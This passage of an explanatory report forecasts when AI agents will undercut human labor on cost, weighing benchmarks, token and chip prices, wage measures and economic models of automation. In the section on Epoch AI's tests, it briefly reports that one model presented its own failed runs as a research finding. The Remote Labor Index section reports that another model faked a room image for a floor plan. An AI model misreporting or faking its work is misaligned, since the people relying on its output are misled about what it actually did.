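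The human cost in the ratio is also uncertain, especially for long tasks. By January 2026, METR's test set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). If the estimates are twice the true times, the true cost ratio on those tasks should be twice the calculated one. This matters more now that horizons have passed a working day. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

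METR could settle most of the dispute by publishing the dollar cost of every run, including failures, for recent models working on the same tasks with the same supporting software. A forecaster could then divide total spending under each cap by the number of successes. If that cost per success rose relative to the cost of a person from one leading model to the next, Ord's worry would be justified. Determining the level of the ratio would also require timing people on more of the long tasks.

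The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's first steps toward measuring cost directly, using an "expenditure horizon", a dollar figure for how cost-effective agents are compared with people. The measure has to combine human pay, the computing used for experiments and the cost of running the AI. Early results were weak on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, but newer models could do better.

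### Comparisons on paid work

METR's tasks are mostly software, which suits AI well. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations and asks professionals to compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported that its models completed the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than the experts, which is a cost ratio of about 0.01. Those figures count only the model's running time and token charges. If checking an attempt takes a quarter as long as doing the job and half of the attempts are good enough, retrying until one passes costs an average of (0.01 + 0.25) ÷ 0.5, or 52% of what the person costs. The AI's price accounts for 2 percentage points of that, and checking accounts for the other 50.

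The comparison between task cost and pay depends on which occupations a benchmark covers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. They argue that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many ordinary tasks. GDPval's selection is better for forecasting the cost of labor because most wages go to ordinary work.

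The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients commissioned, including ring designs, floor plans and animated advertisements. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of projects on which the best AI did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year.

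The testers capped spending at $50 per project for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and at $150 for Claude Fable 5, which has higher token prices. Dividing the cap by the success rate gives the maximum cost per accepted project, not counting the cost of checking the work.

| Model | Accepted projects | Spending cap | Most an accepted project could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |
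| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |

The last column is also the break-even price for a client who tries the AI once and hires a freelancer if it fails. An attempt with Fable 5 costs up to $150 and saves the freelancer's fee 15.8% of the time, so it is sure to save money on average only if the fee is above about $950. The actual threshold is lower, because most projects cost less than the cap. The success rate nearly doubled from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 while the cap tripled, so the improvement may not have made a finished project cheaper.

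The testers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. They tuned it on older models until it accepted about 3% of projects, as the human judges did. But it was too lenient with newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.25%. Even if it caught every good project, about two-thirds of the work it accepted was bad. For one floor plan, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of the room. Catching this required opening the 3D model, which current agents do unreliably. A forecaster therefore can't assume that AI will soon do the checking at AI prices, at least for work of this kind.

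Agents were no less likely to succeed on the freelance projects that took people longer. AI still cannot do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but agents finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The time horizon has no clear meaning for work like this, so a cost ratio measured at METR's horizon does not apply to it.

Success rates are also low on other tests of professional work. BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* gives results from Agents' Last Exam, a set of more than 1,500 tasks from 55 professions. GPT-5.5 passed 24% at an average of $3.80 per task, and Fable 5 passed 22% at $15.70. The cost per success is therefore $16 for GPT-5.5 and $71 for Fable 5. Adding a $15 check to each attempt raises these costs to $78 and $140.

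These figures depend on what counts as a pass. Artificial Analysis grades agents on 91 office tasks that require sorting through thousands of messy files. In June 2026, Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. At that rate, an employer who needs every criterion met would need about 33 attempts on average if attempts were independent, and probably more because they are unlikely to be. An employer willing to fix small mistakes may need only one attempt.

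Epoch AI has run this kind of test on its own work. In the first round, in October 2026, six models did 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI newsletter). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. In one case, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newer models did not meet the employee standard either.

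At that standard the success rate is close to zero, so the cost per success without human help is extremely high even if tokens are cheap. The models could still save money if a person can repair their work faster than they could do the job from scratch. The cost is then C + K + F, where F is the cost of the repair. In the two-hour example, a $5 attempt with $15 of checking saves money if the repair takes less than an hour and 40 minutes. A score of 65% does not show how long the repair takes, because the missing 35% may be the hardest part. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI does better on the easier criteria.

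Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The cost per completed result for such a task can fall suddenly when a new model becomes reliable enough, even if token prices have not changed.

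## List prices, true costs and wages

The cost ratio R is what an employer pays for AI divided by what the same work costs when a person does it. A forecaster can pick the wrong figure for either one. The AI figure could be the list price for tokens, the lower price many customers pay, or the seller's own cost. The human figure could be the wage, the larger cost to the employer, or the going rate for freelancers.

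### Posted prices and paid prices

Sellers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads. On Anthropic's Opus models, written tokens cost five times as much, according to PitchBook (2026).

Agents mostly reread text that the seller's system has already processed. Sellers keep that text in a cache and charge much less to read it again. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, and Epoch AI calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. It assumes that the agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes and that 80% of its reading comes from the cache. At $5 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output, the bill is:

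- 25 million fresh input tokens: $125
- 100 million cached input tokens: $50
- 5 million output tokens: $125

Without the cache, the same work would cost $750. The customer pays an average of $2.31 per million tokens, while Zhu's blend of three parts input to one part output gives a price of $10. A forecaster who multiplied the blended price by the token count would estimate the day's bill at $1,300.

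The price paid can also fall while the posted price stays the same. If the cached share of the reading rose from 80% to 95%, the $300 bill would drop to about $216. That saving is as large as the one from eight months of price declines on Zhu's quality-adjusted index.

Other discounts are harder to track. OpenAI and Anthropic have sold batch processing at half the list price to customers who can wait up to a day for answers, and large customers negotiate unpublished terms. Subscriptions have no listed price per token. Epoch AI points out that subscription fees have mostly stayed the same while the prices developers pay per token fell sharply. Anthropic has reduced its subscribers' quotas at peak hours. Halving a quota doubles the effective price per token for a customer who uses all of it, but the change does not appear in a series of posted prices.

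The average price that customers pay captures some of this. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), the average price weighted by token volume fell 39% in a single month, which in log terms is about as much as Zhu's index falls in a year. But this average also falls when customers move to cheaper models.

### What it costs to serve a token

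Sellers' costs per token depend heavily on how busy their chips are. PitchBook points out that a price cut therefore reduces the seller's margin unless savings from better hardware or busier chips offset it.

Outside estimates of serving cost vary widely. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models, and that Kimi K2.6, at $4 per million output tokens, sells for close to its serving cost. But Epoch AI's own capacity model, at $2.80 per chip-hour, gives a cost of 14 cents per million for short requests. The two figures differ by a factor of almost 30, though idle chips and longer requests could explain part of the gap.

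Company accounts give a firmer limit on the cost of answering customers' requests. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. That spending also covers other work, such as training, so the computing for customers' requests took at most 58 cents.

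The true share may be much lower. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, points to a figure in Anthropic's prospectus that can't include all of the company's computing costs. If it counts only the computing that serves paying customers, that computing cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

A company can charge more than its serving cost and still lose money overall. OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show about $13 billion of revenue against $34 billion of costs (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*), so it would have had to charge 2.6 times as much to break even on the same sales. If prices rose by that factor, a crossover would come almost two years later at Zhu's 40% rate, or about four months later at the 13-fold rate for a fixed benchmark score. By contrast, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an adjusted operating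 margin of 11% for Anthropic in the third quarter, so its customers as a group were covering its costs on that measure.

Employers base their decisions on the price they pay, so R should use that price. The serving cost indicates how far the price could fall without technical progress, and the AI company's total costs indicate how far it might have to rise if investors stopped covering losses.

### Chip rents in a shortage

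Advertised chip rents also differ from the rents customers pay. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of transaction prices was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Both are high for a chip from 2022. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents rose 40% in 2026 and attributed the rise to demand for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its coding agent, demand for open models, and demand from newly funded AI companies. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* is a longer series that tracks median advertised rents across 75 providers.

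| Chips released | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and later (such as the B200 and B300) | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 (such as the A100 and H100) | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Earlier | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The top row exaggerates the increase because the B300 was not on sale in 2024, so the later median covers better chips. The middle row is more informative. If renters paid the same price for performance on old and new chips, an old chip's rent would have fallen at the 0.40 log rate at which performance per dollar rose, from $1.35 to about $0.59. The actual rent was 2.7 times that.

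Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens customers use grows about 10-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone could generate 20 billion tokens a second with short requests, but only 500 million if each request carried 128,000 tokens of context. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who made the estimate, put potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, though they say these figures are rough. The chips could easily meet that demand with short requests, but might not with the long ones that coding agents send. Stewart describes the article as informal and as Emberson and Sevilla's own view.

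A shortage separates price from cost. When sellers can't produce as much as customers want, the price rises until enough customers drop out, whatever a token costs to make. If demand at an unchanged price grows by a factor of D in a year and capacity by a factor of S, the price changes by a factor of

(D ÷ S)^(1/ε)

Here ε is the price elasticity, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises 1%. If D is 10, S is 3.4 and ε is 1, the price nearly triples. If better software also doubles the output of every chip, the cost of a token halves and capacity grows 6.8-fold, but the price still rises 47%.

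The 10-fold figure is too high for this calculation because part of the growth in use came from falling prices. If prices fell 40% over the year and the elasticity was 1, use would have grown only about 6-fold at an unchanged price. With capacity growing 3.4-fold, the price would still rise by about three-quarters.

Yet in November 2026 average token prices fell while chip rents rose. Emberson and Sevilla had predicted something like this. They expected a shortage to push up the price of the largest models while everyday users moved to smaller ones that improve quickly. That shift would lower the average price even if the best models got no cheaper. An employer whose job runs well on a small model can largely ignore the shortage, but a job that only the largest models can do may stay expensive until the shortage ends.

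Scarcity can also raise the cost of making a chip. Memory's share of AI chips' component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

### Measures of pay

Forecasting the human labor cost in the ratio requires a current dollar amount and a growth rate. The growth rate comes from the US Employment Cost Index, which tracks wages and benefits for a fixed mix of jobs, much as a matched-model index tracks the same products over time. The Employment Cost Index therefore does not jump when average pay rises only because low-paid workers have lost their jobs.

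R can't come from the index, because the index has no dollar level. Poleg's *The Price of Compute Collapsed. The Price of Labor Didn't* charts the index against the price of the best available computing hardware. Compensation rose and the price of computing collapsed. Both series are set to 100 in 2010, so the lines start at the same point by construction, and Poleg warns that the gap between them does not measure whether machines can replace workers. A forecaster can take only the sum g + w from the chart, and only for 32-bit arithmetic.

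Median pay for US software developers, for example, was $133,080 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or about $64 an hour over 2,080 paid hours. Benefits make up about 30% of private employers' spending on compensation across all occupations, so dividing $64 by 0.7 gives total compensation of $91 an hour. The 1.3 multiplier used in *AlphaEval* gives only $83, because it adds 30% of the wage, whereas benefits are 30% of total compensation. The $91 already includes paid leave, so a forecaster who also divided annual pay by the hours actually worked would count leave twice.

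Offices, equipment, software and management add more. If they add 25%, the employer's full cost is $114 an hour. A freelancer's rate has to cover benefits and unpaid time between projects, but an employer can hire a freelancer in a country where pay is lower, at a rate of, say, $40 an hour.

The table assumes that the $300 of tokens in the Apple example did everything a developer does in an eight-hour day, which no study has established. It divides the cost of the tokens by the cost of the developer's day, leaving out failed attempts and checking. The bottom row uses Anthropic's 58 cents per dollar of revenue as an upper limit on the cost of serving the tokens.

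| Cost of the tokens | Wage ($512) | Total compensation ($731) | With overheads ($914) | Freelancer ($320) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price, no cache: $750 | 1.47 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 2.34 |
| Price paid, with cache: $300 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Computing cost to the seller: $174 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

The same day of work costs either more than twice as much with AI as without it, or less than a fifth as much. These two figures differ 12-fold, and a price decline of that size would take 4.9 years at Zhu's rate and about one year at the 13-fold rate.

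The middle row is right for an employer's decision today. The right column depends on what the employer would stop paying for. Replacing one member of a team saves that person's compensation but not the office lease, while closing a whole department also saves most of the overheads. If the employer would otherwise have hired a freelancer, only the freelancer's rate is relevant, and the AI saves 6% before the cost of checking its work.

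### When computing and wages set each other's price

The crossover formula treats the price of AI and the level of pay as separate trends, but if computing can replace labor on a large scale, each affects the other. Suppose half a chip-hour does an hour of the developer's work. At $2.80 per chip-hour, the computing costs $1.40 and replaces $91 of compensation. Employers would gain from renting more chips at any rent below $183 an hour. Their bids would push rents up, and developers competing with the chips would have to accept lower pay. The point at which the computing costs as much as the labor it replaces depends on how many chips there are compared with the work to be done.

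Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where this process ends. There are two assumptions. AI becomes able to do every kind of work, given some finite amount of computing that can differ from job to job, and the world's supply of computing grows without limit. Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. The argument has three steps:

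1. Computing keeps growing and the number of people does not. If people alone did some bottleneck work, it would hold back everything else, so the economy eventually uses computing for all of it.
2. Once computing does the same work as people, an hour of labor is worth the computing it saves. The wage equals the price of computing multiplied by the amount needed to replace the worker on the most computing-intensive task that worker does.
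3. That amount is fixed, so wages stop growing with the economy. Labor's share of income falls toward zero as computing expands.

People who do supplementary work still have jobs, but their pay stays below the cost of replacing them. If their pay rose above that cost, employers would automate the work.

The path to this end point depends on whether chips or better algorithms are in short supply. If AI can already do the work but chips are scarce, the price of computing falls steadily, total wages rise, and firms first automate the tasks that need the least computing. If chips are plentiful but algorithms still need to improve, each advance can make the price of computing jump and suddenly cut the pay of people whose work it automates. Restrepo expects the real path could mix the two. The rise in H100 rents when use of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code grew rapidly looks like one of those jumps,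 though chips were also scarce at the time.

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so the wider economy must pay them at least that much.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a much bleaker result for wages. In their model, tasks are ranked by how much computing they need. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. Each task is necessary for the others to be useful, so people earn a premium as long as the tasks only they can do are scarce relative to the stock of capital, meaning machines, buildings and chips. When automation outpaces investment in capital, workers crowd into the few tasks left, the premium disappears, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns.

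| Scenario | Tasks automated | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of those remaining each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many at once, then a long tail | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

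Korinek and Suh's parameter values imply that wages collapse to about 64% below their starting level in the two AGI scenarios. Under their formulas, if human-only tasks never run out, faster automation raises wage growth until it removes 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Automation faster than that slows wage growth, and above 18% a year wages collapse.

The two papers reach different conclusions about whether workers lose because they use different starting points. Restrepo compares wages after AI with those in an economy with no computing, where labor is the only input. Korinek and Suh start from an economy where capital already does 61% of tasks, which is why workers earn a premium. The wage after the collapse in their model equals what people would earn with no machines, so Restrepo's guarantee holds there too. That is little comfort to someone whose pay today depends on working alongside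 machines that others own. Restrepo accepts that the guarantee fails if production needs other scarce resources, because a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks the scope for harm is limited, however.

Korinek and Suh's analysis of chips matters for price forecasts because it implies that today's high chip rents are temporary, although they say this phase may last a long time. In their account, when AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks, there are too few chips to do them, so a chip earns as much as the labor it replaces and all new investment goes into chips. Wages fall until machines have taken over every task in the group, and then recover. The return on chips falls until it matches the return on other capital.

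Critics mostly question the assumption that computing can do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is named for the observation that seeing, walking and handling objects are easy for people but need enormous amounts of computation. If physical bottleneck work needs far more computing than is available, people could keep doing it for a long time and earn a positive share of income. They would keep that share permanently only if computing never became able to do the work or its supply stopped growing. Each of those conditions contradicts one of Restrepo's assumptions, so the objection is mainly about timing.

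A rough calculation shows how much the timing could vary. The same paper puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² FLOP/s in 2025. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, matching 8 billion people would take 800 times that capacity, which growth of 3.4-fold a year would reach in about five and a half years. At 10¹⁸ per brain, the top of the range that Restrepo cites, it would take about eleven years. For the work they can do, current models need much less computing than brain estimates suggest, and nobody knows how much computing a lot of physical work would require.

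Korinek and Suh also consider other factors that could change their results. Society may reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people, which would keep labor scarce. If AI also speeds up research, productivity could rise so fast that even workers without a premium earn more. But if a scarce resource such as land or minerals accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even in the business-as-usual scenario.

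If automating one occupation would take only a small share of the world's chips, a forecaster can still treat the price of AI and wage growth as separate. A forecast in which AI takes over a large part of all work should also estimate how many chips that requires. If there aren't enough, employers bid up chip rents until AI costs as much as the workers they have not yet replaced. The cost ratio for those workers then stays near 1 until more chips arrive.

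## One forecast run with each measure

Suppose AI costs ten times as much as a person on some task today, and pay rises at a log rate of 0.035 a year, slightly faster than the 0.03 in earlier examples. The only unknown left in the crossover formula, ln(R) / (g + w), is g, the log rate at which AI gets cheaper. The table takes g from each price measure in turn. All rates are in nominal dollars, to match the pay figure.

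| What the measure prices | Log rate | Crossover | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token from the same model (matched-model index) | 0.07 | 22 years | |
| Chip performance | 0.37 | 5.7 years | 4.5 to 7.3 years |
| A token at constant quality (hedonic index) | 0.51 | 4.2 years | 2.5 to 16 years |
| A fixed score, falling 5-fold a year | 1.61 | 1.4 years | 11 months to 2.5 years |
| A fixed score, falling 13-fold a year | 2.56 | 11 months | 9 to 14 months |
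| A completed task | at most 0.48 | 4.5 years or never | |

The ranges for chips and the hedonic index come from the sources' statistical intervals. The range for the fivefold fall uses the interval Gundlach and colleagues give for GPQA Diamond, and the range for the 13-fold fall is the spread between types of benchmark. The last row uses Zhu's three estimates, and the cost per task rises in two of them.

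The last three rows show the price of a result, while the first three show the price of something an employer buys to get one. The 22-year date applies to an employer who keeps using today's model until wages rise to match its price, which hardly anyone would do. The chip date would be right if hardware improved and everything else stayed the same, including the model, the software and the seller's margin.

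The hedonic date assumes that the job always takes the same number of tokens and that the employer pays the market's average price for a given quality. Zhu's rate for the cheapest model better than three-quarters of the January 2025 market is 0.84, but it could be anywhere from 0.22 to 1.45 depending on which plausible capability scores Zhu uses. The range is wide partly because only about seven models cleared that bar at the start. For an employer who buys that model, the crossover could come anywhere from a year and a half to nine years out.

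The fixed-score rows give the relevant forecast if the benchmark score is a fair measure of ability to do the job. The interval for SWE-bench Verified is so wide that the crossover could come in eight months or never.

Both rows also assume a constant rate, whereas Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows over two years from 75-fold a year to 4.7-fold a year. The slowdown matters most for tasks where AI starts out far more expensive than a person. If AI costs a thousand times as much, a steady 13-fold fall each year closes the gap in 2.7 years. If models reached the required level two years ago and the price now falls only 4.7-fold a year, closing the gap takes 4.4 years.

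### Adding token growth and checking

The next table shows the forecast rerun with two changes, made one at a time. In the first, the AI uses three times as many tokens on the task each year. In the second, a person has to check the result, which takes half as long as doing the job.

| Measure | Original date | Tokens triple each year | Checking takes half the job's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | 22 years | never | 29 years |
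| Chip performance | 5.7 years | never | 7.4 years |
| Hedonic index | 4.2 years | never | 5.5 years |
| Fixed score, 5-fold | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| Fixed score, 13-fold | 11 months | 11 months | 14 months |

Token growth eliminates the crossover in the first three rows because those measures leave out how many tokens a task takes. On the hedonic index, AI would cost about 160 times as much as the person after five years. Growth much slower than threefold would also prevent a crossover. It takes only 11% a year for the matched-model index, 50% for chips and 72% for the hedonic index. Korinek and McKelvey found that answers to benchmark questions became 2.2 times as long each year, which is faster than all three rates.

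The fixed-score rows don't change because Gundlach and colleagues measure the price of a whole benchmark run, and Roodman and Bye measure the price per question. Both prices already include any change in the number of tokens. Subtracting token growth again would move the fivefold date from 1.4 years to 4.2, and the 13-fold date from 11 months to a year and a half.

The effect of token growth on the forecast depends on its cause. If jobs get longer, the person's cost rises too, and the ratio may not change. If newer models use more tokens to produce better work than the job requires, the employer can keep using a cheaper model. Token growth delays the crossover when the required standard rises along with the best models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. For an employer who always needs that model, the cost ratio would rise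 from 10 to between 29 and 174 in one year.

Checking has a much smaller effect in the table, but the effect grows sharply as the check approaches the length of the job. If the check takes 90% as long as the job, every original date doubles.

Failed attempts need checking too, so a less reliable model leaves less time for each check. At a 40% success rate on a one-hour job, a check longer than 24 minutes rules out a crossover even if the AI is free. At an 80% success rate, the limit is 48 minutes.

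### When AI is already cheap

On the METR tasks that models complete, computing costs about 3% of what a person costs. With R = 0.03, the formula puts the crossover 33 years ago on the matched-model index, six years ago on the hedonic index and 16 months ago at the 13-fold rate. These dates are meaningless because the formula assumes that AI could always do the task at some price. The crossover came when a model first became able to do the work, and that date can't be found from any price measure.

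The success rate that AI needs depends on the costs of an attempt (C), a check (K) and a person (H). Trying the AI pays off when

p > (C + K) ÷ H

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The condition is the same whether the employer retries until the AI succeeds or gives the first failure to a person, although retrying also requires that a failed task have the same chance the next time.

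The engineer in the earlier example spends $3.60 on computing for each attempt at a one-hour task and $20 on checking the result, so the AI has to succeed about 20% of the time to break even. If the price of computing falls 13-fold, that threshold drops only to 17%. Cutting the check to five minutes, with computing at the old price, lowers it to 11%.

A forecast for such a task should therefore extrapolate ability. If METR's time horizon starts at one working week and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, agents will complete half of four-week software tasks in about seven months and half of year-long ones in about 20 months. They will pass a 20% success rate earlier. These dates are probably too early for work without automatic tests, since agents do worse when people judge the whole result.

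### A published forecast for computer vision

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, made a forecast of this kind for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Like earlier studies, theirs examined which tasks AI might be able to do, but it also examined whether a firm would save money by using AI.

They went through the US Labor Department's database of job tasks and picked out 420 that depend on looking at something, such as inspecting products for defects. They surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate a system would have to be. They then compared two costs over a system's assumed five-year life, discounting future years at 5%:

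- **The AI system:** engineering, data and training at the start, then maintenance, retraining and running costs.
- **The workers:** wages, multiplied by 1.45 to cover benefits, for the share of working time that the task takes.

The system's engineering cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over five years that is about $2.9 million in present value, so a firm must spend more than about $630,000 a year on pay and benefits for a task to justify the engineering alone. In Svanberg and colleagues' example of a small bakery, checking ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's time. For five bakers earning $48,000 a year, that is about $14,000 of their time a year. With benefits included, a bakery would need roughly 150 bakers to justify the engineering cost.

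Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming. Firms would have saved money by automating the tasks behind 23% of that pay, or 0.4% of all pay. If a single system could do each task for the whole economy, the 23% would rise to 88%, because the savings on millions of workers' pay would cover one set of fixed costs. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen soon, since firms are slow to adopt shared platforms and often reluctant to hand over their data.

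The price of computing hardly affected the share worth automating, even when the chip price ranged from $0.10 to $1 an hour. Svanberg and colleagues assumed $0.34 for an hour of a modest chip and at most one chip-hour for each hour of human work, or about $800 a year to replace a full-time worker. Their formula reduces computing costs by 18% a year instead of the intended 22%, because it divides by 1.22 instead of multiplying by 0.78, but the error is too small to matter. Accuracy, data and engineering costs mattered more, although no single change raised the share above 33%.

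They then assumed that the cost of the whole system would fall at a steady rate from 2022. With a 50% fall each year, AI would have the cost advantage in half of vision work by 2026. With a 10% fall, it would still have the advantage in less than half in 2042. Four years at 50% is a 16-fold fall, which would take 26 years at 10%, or until 2048. At the 40% a year that Zhu finds for quality-adjusted token prices, it would take about five and a half years. But a token price is the wrong measure here, because most of the cost was engineering and data. As Svanberg and colleagues point out, the parts of a system that get cheaper quickly soon make up little of its cost, so the total can then fall only about as fast as the slowest part.

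The forecast is now mainly of historical interest. Its engineering costs come from a single case study, and its training costs are based on a model design from 2014. The cost of reaching a fixed score on language benchmarks kept falling about 13-fold a year, and general models now do many tasks that once needed a dedicated system, whereas Svanberg and colleagues expected general-purpose models to improve more slowly as training became more expensive. AI agents also increasingly build software, so the largest fixed cost in the forecast may fall faster than it does in the forecast's faster scenario.

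The earlier study assumed that a firm automates a task completely or not at all. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, instead lets the firm choose how accurate a system to buy and leave the remaining work to people. It estimates that firms would save money by automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation.

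The 23% and 11% figures may measure slightly different things, because the earlier one counts all the pay for a task and the later one seems to count only the work the AI takes over. The drop therefore doesn't show that automation became less attractive. Still, the 11% figure is no evidence that AI has won half of vision work by 2026, as the 50% scenario projected.

Li and colleagues argue that partial automation will often be the cheapest choice permanently, because the last few points of accuracy cost so much. In the 2024 study's cost function, halving a system's error rate takes about 320 times as much data. If the work left to people shrinks in proportion to the error rate, a 13-fold fall in the price of data would cut that work by only about a quarter.

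That function describes models fine-tuned for one visual task, and its data stop at 95% accuracy, so extending it to general-purpose models is a guess. Li and colleagues expect the same pattern in language models, but their estimates cover only vision. If they are right, AI takes over a job one part at a time, each with its own crossover date, and people may keep doing the last part for a long time.

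### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure | Rate to start from |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing will a chip budget buy? | Performance per dollar | 45% more each year |
| How much more AI is the economy producing? | Quality-adjusted index | Log rate of 0.34 to 0.89 |
| When will today's best ability be cheap? | Price at a fixed score | 75-fold fall a year at first, 4.7-fold after two years |
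| When will AI undercut a person at a given job? | Cost per completed task | Measure the starting ratio, then use the fixed-score rate for the machine's part |

**Chip budgets.** Companies set budgets in nominal dollars, so the nominal 45% applies instead of the inflation-adjusted 49%. Single years can differ greatly from the trend. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of purchased chips rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025. A buyer who planned for 2025 by assuming another 23% gain would have gotten about 55% more computing than expected. These figures cover only the accelerators, which make up about half the cost of an installed rack.

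Estimates of growth in real output can depend heavily on the choice of deflator. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing grew 2.45-fold in 2024. Dividing that by a price index that falls at Zhu's matched-model rate gives 2.6-fold growth in real output. The hedonic rate gives 4.1-fold growth, and Korinek and McKelvey's price index for inference gives 39-fold. The hedonic rate is the best of the three despite its wide interval because, as Zhu argues, a deflator has to cover products of every quality and account for errors in measuring that quality.

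**The lag until today's ability is cheap.** This lag doesn't depend on pay, so the time for a price to fall by a factor of F is ln(F) / g. A new ability becomes a hundred times cheaper in about 1.4 years if its price decline slows steadily from Roodman and Bye's early rate to their later one. If the price falls fivefold every year, it takes 2.9 years. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

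**The date AI undercuts a person on a given job.** The starting ratio must come from the job itself. The employer can run several models on a sample of the work and record the total spending, including failed attempts, the share of results that pass, and the time people spend checking. If too few results pass, the date depends on AI ability, and the employer should repeat the test with each new generation of models. If enough pass but the AI is too expensive, the forecaster subtracts the cost of checking from the person's cost, then applies to the AI's share of the cost the rate at which prices fall for abilities AI has had for that long.
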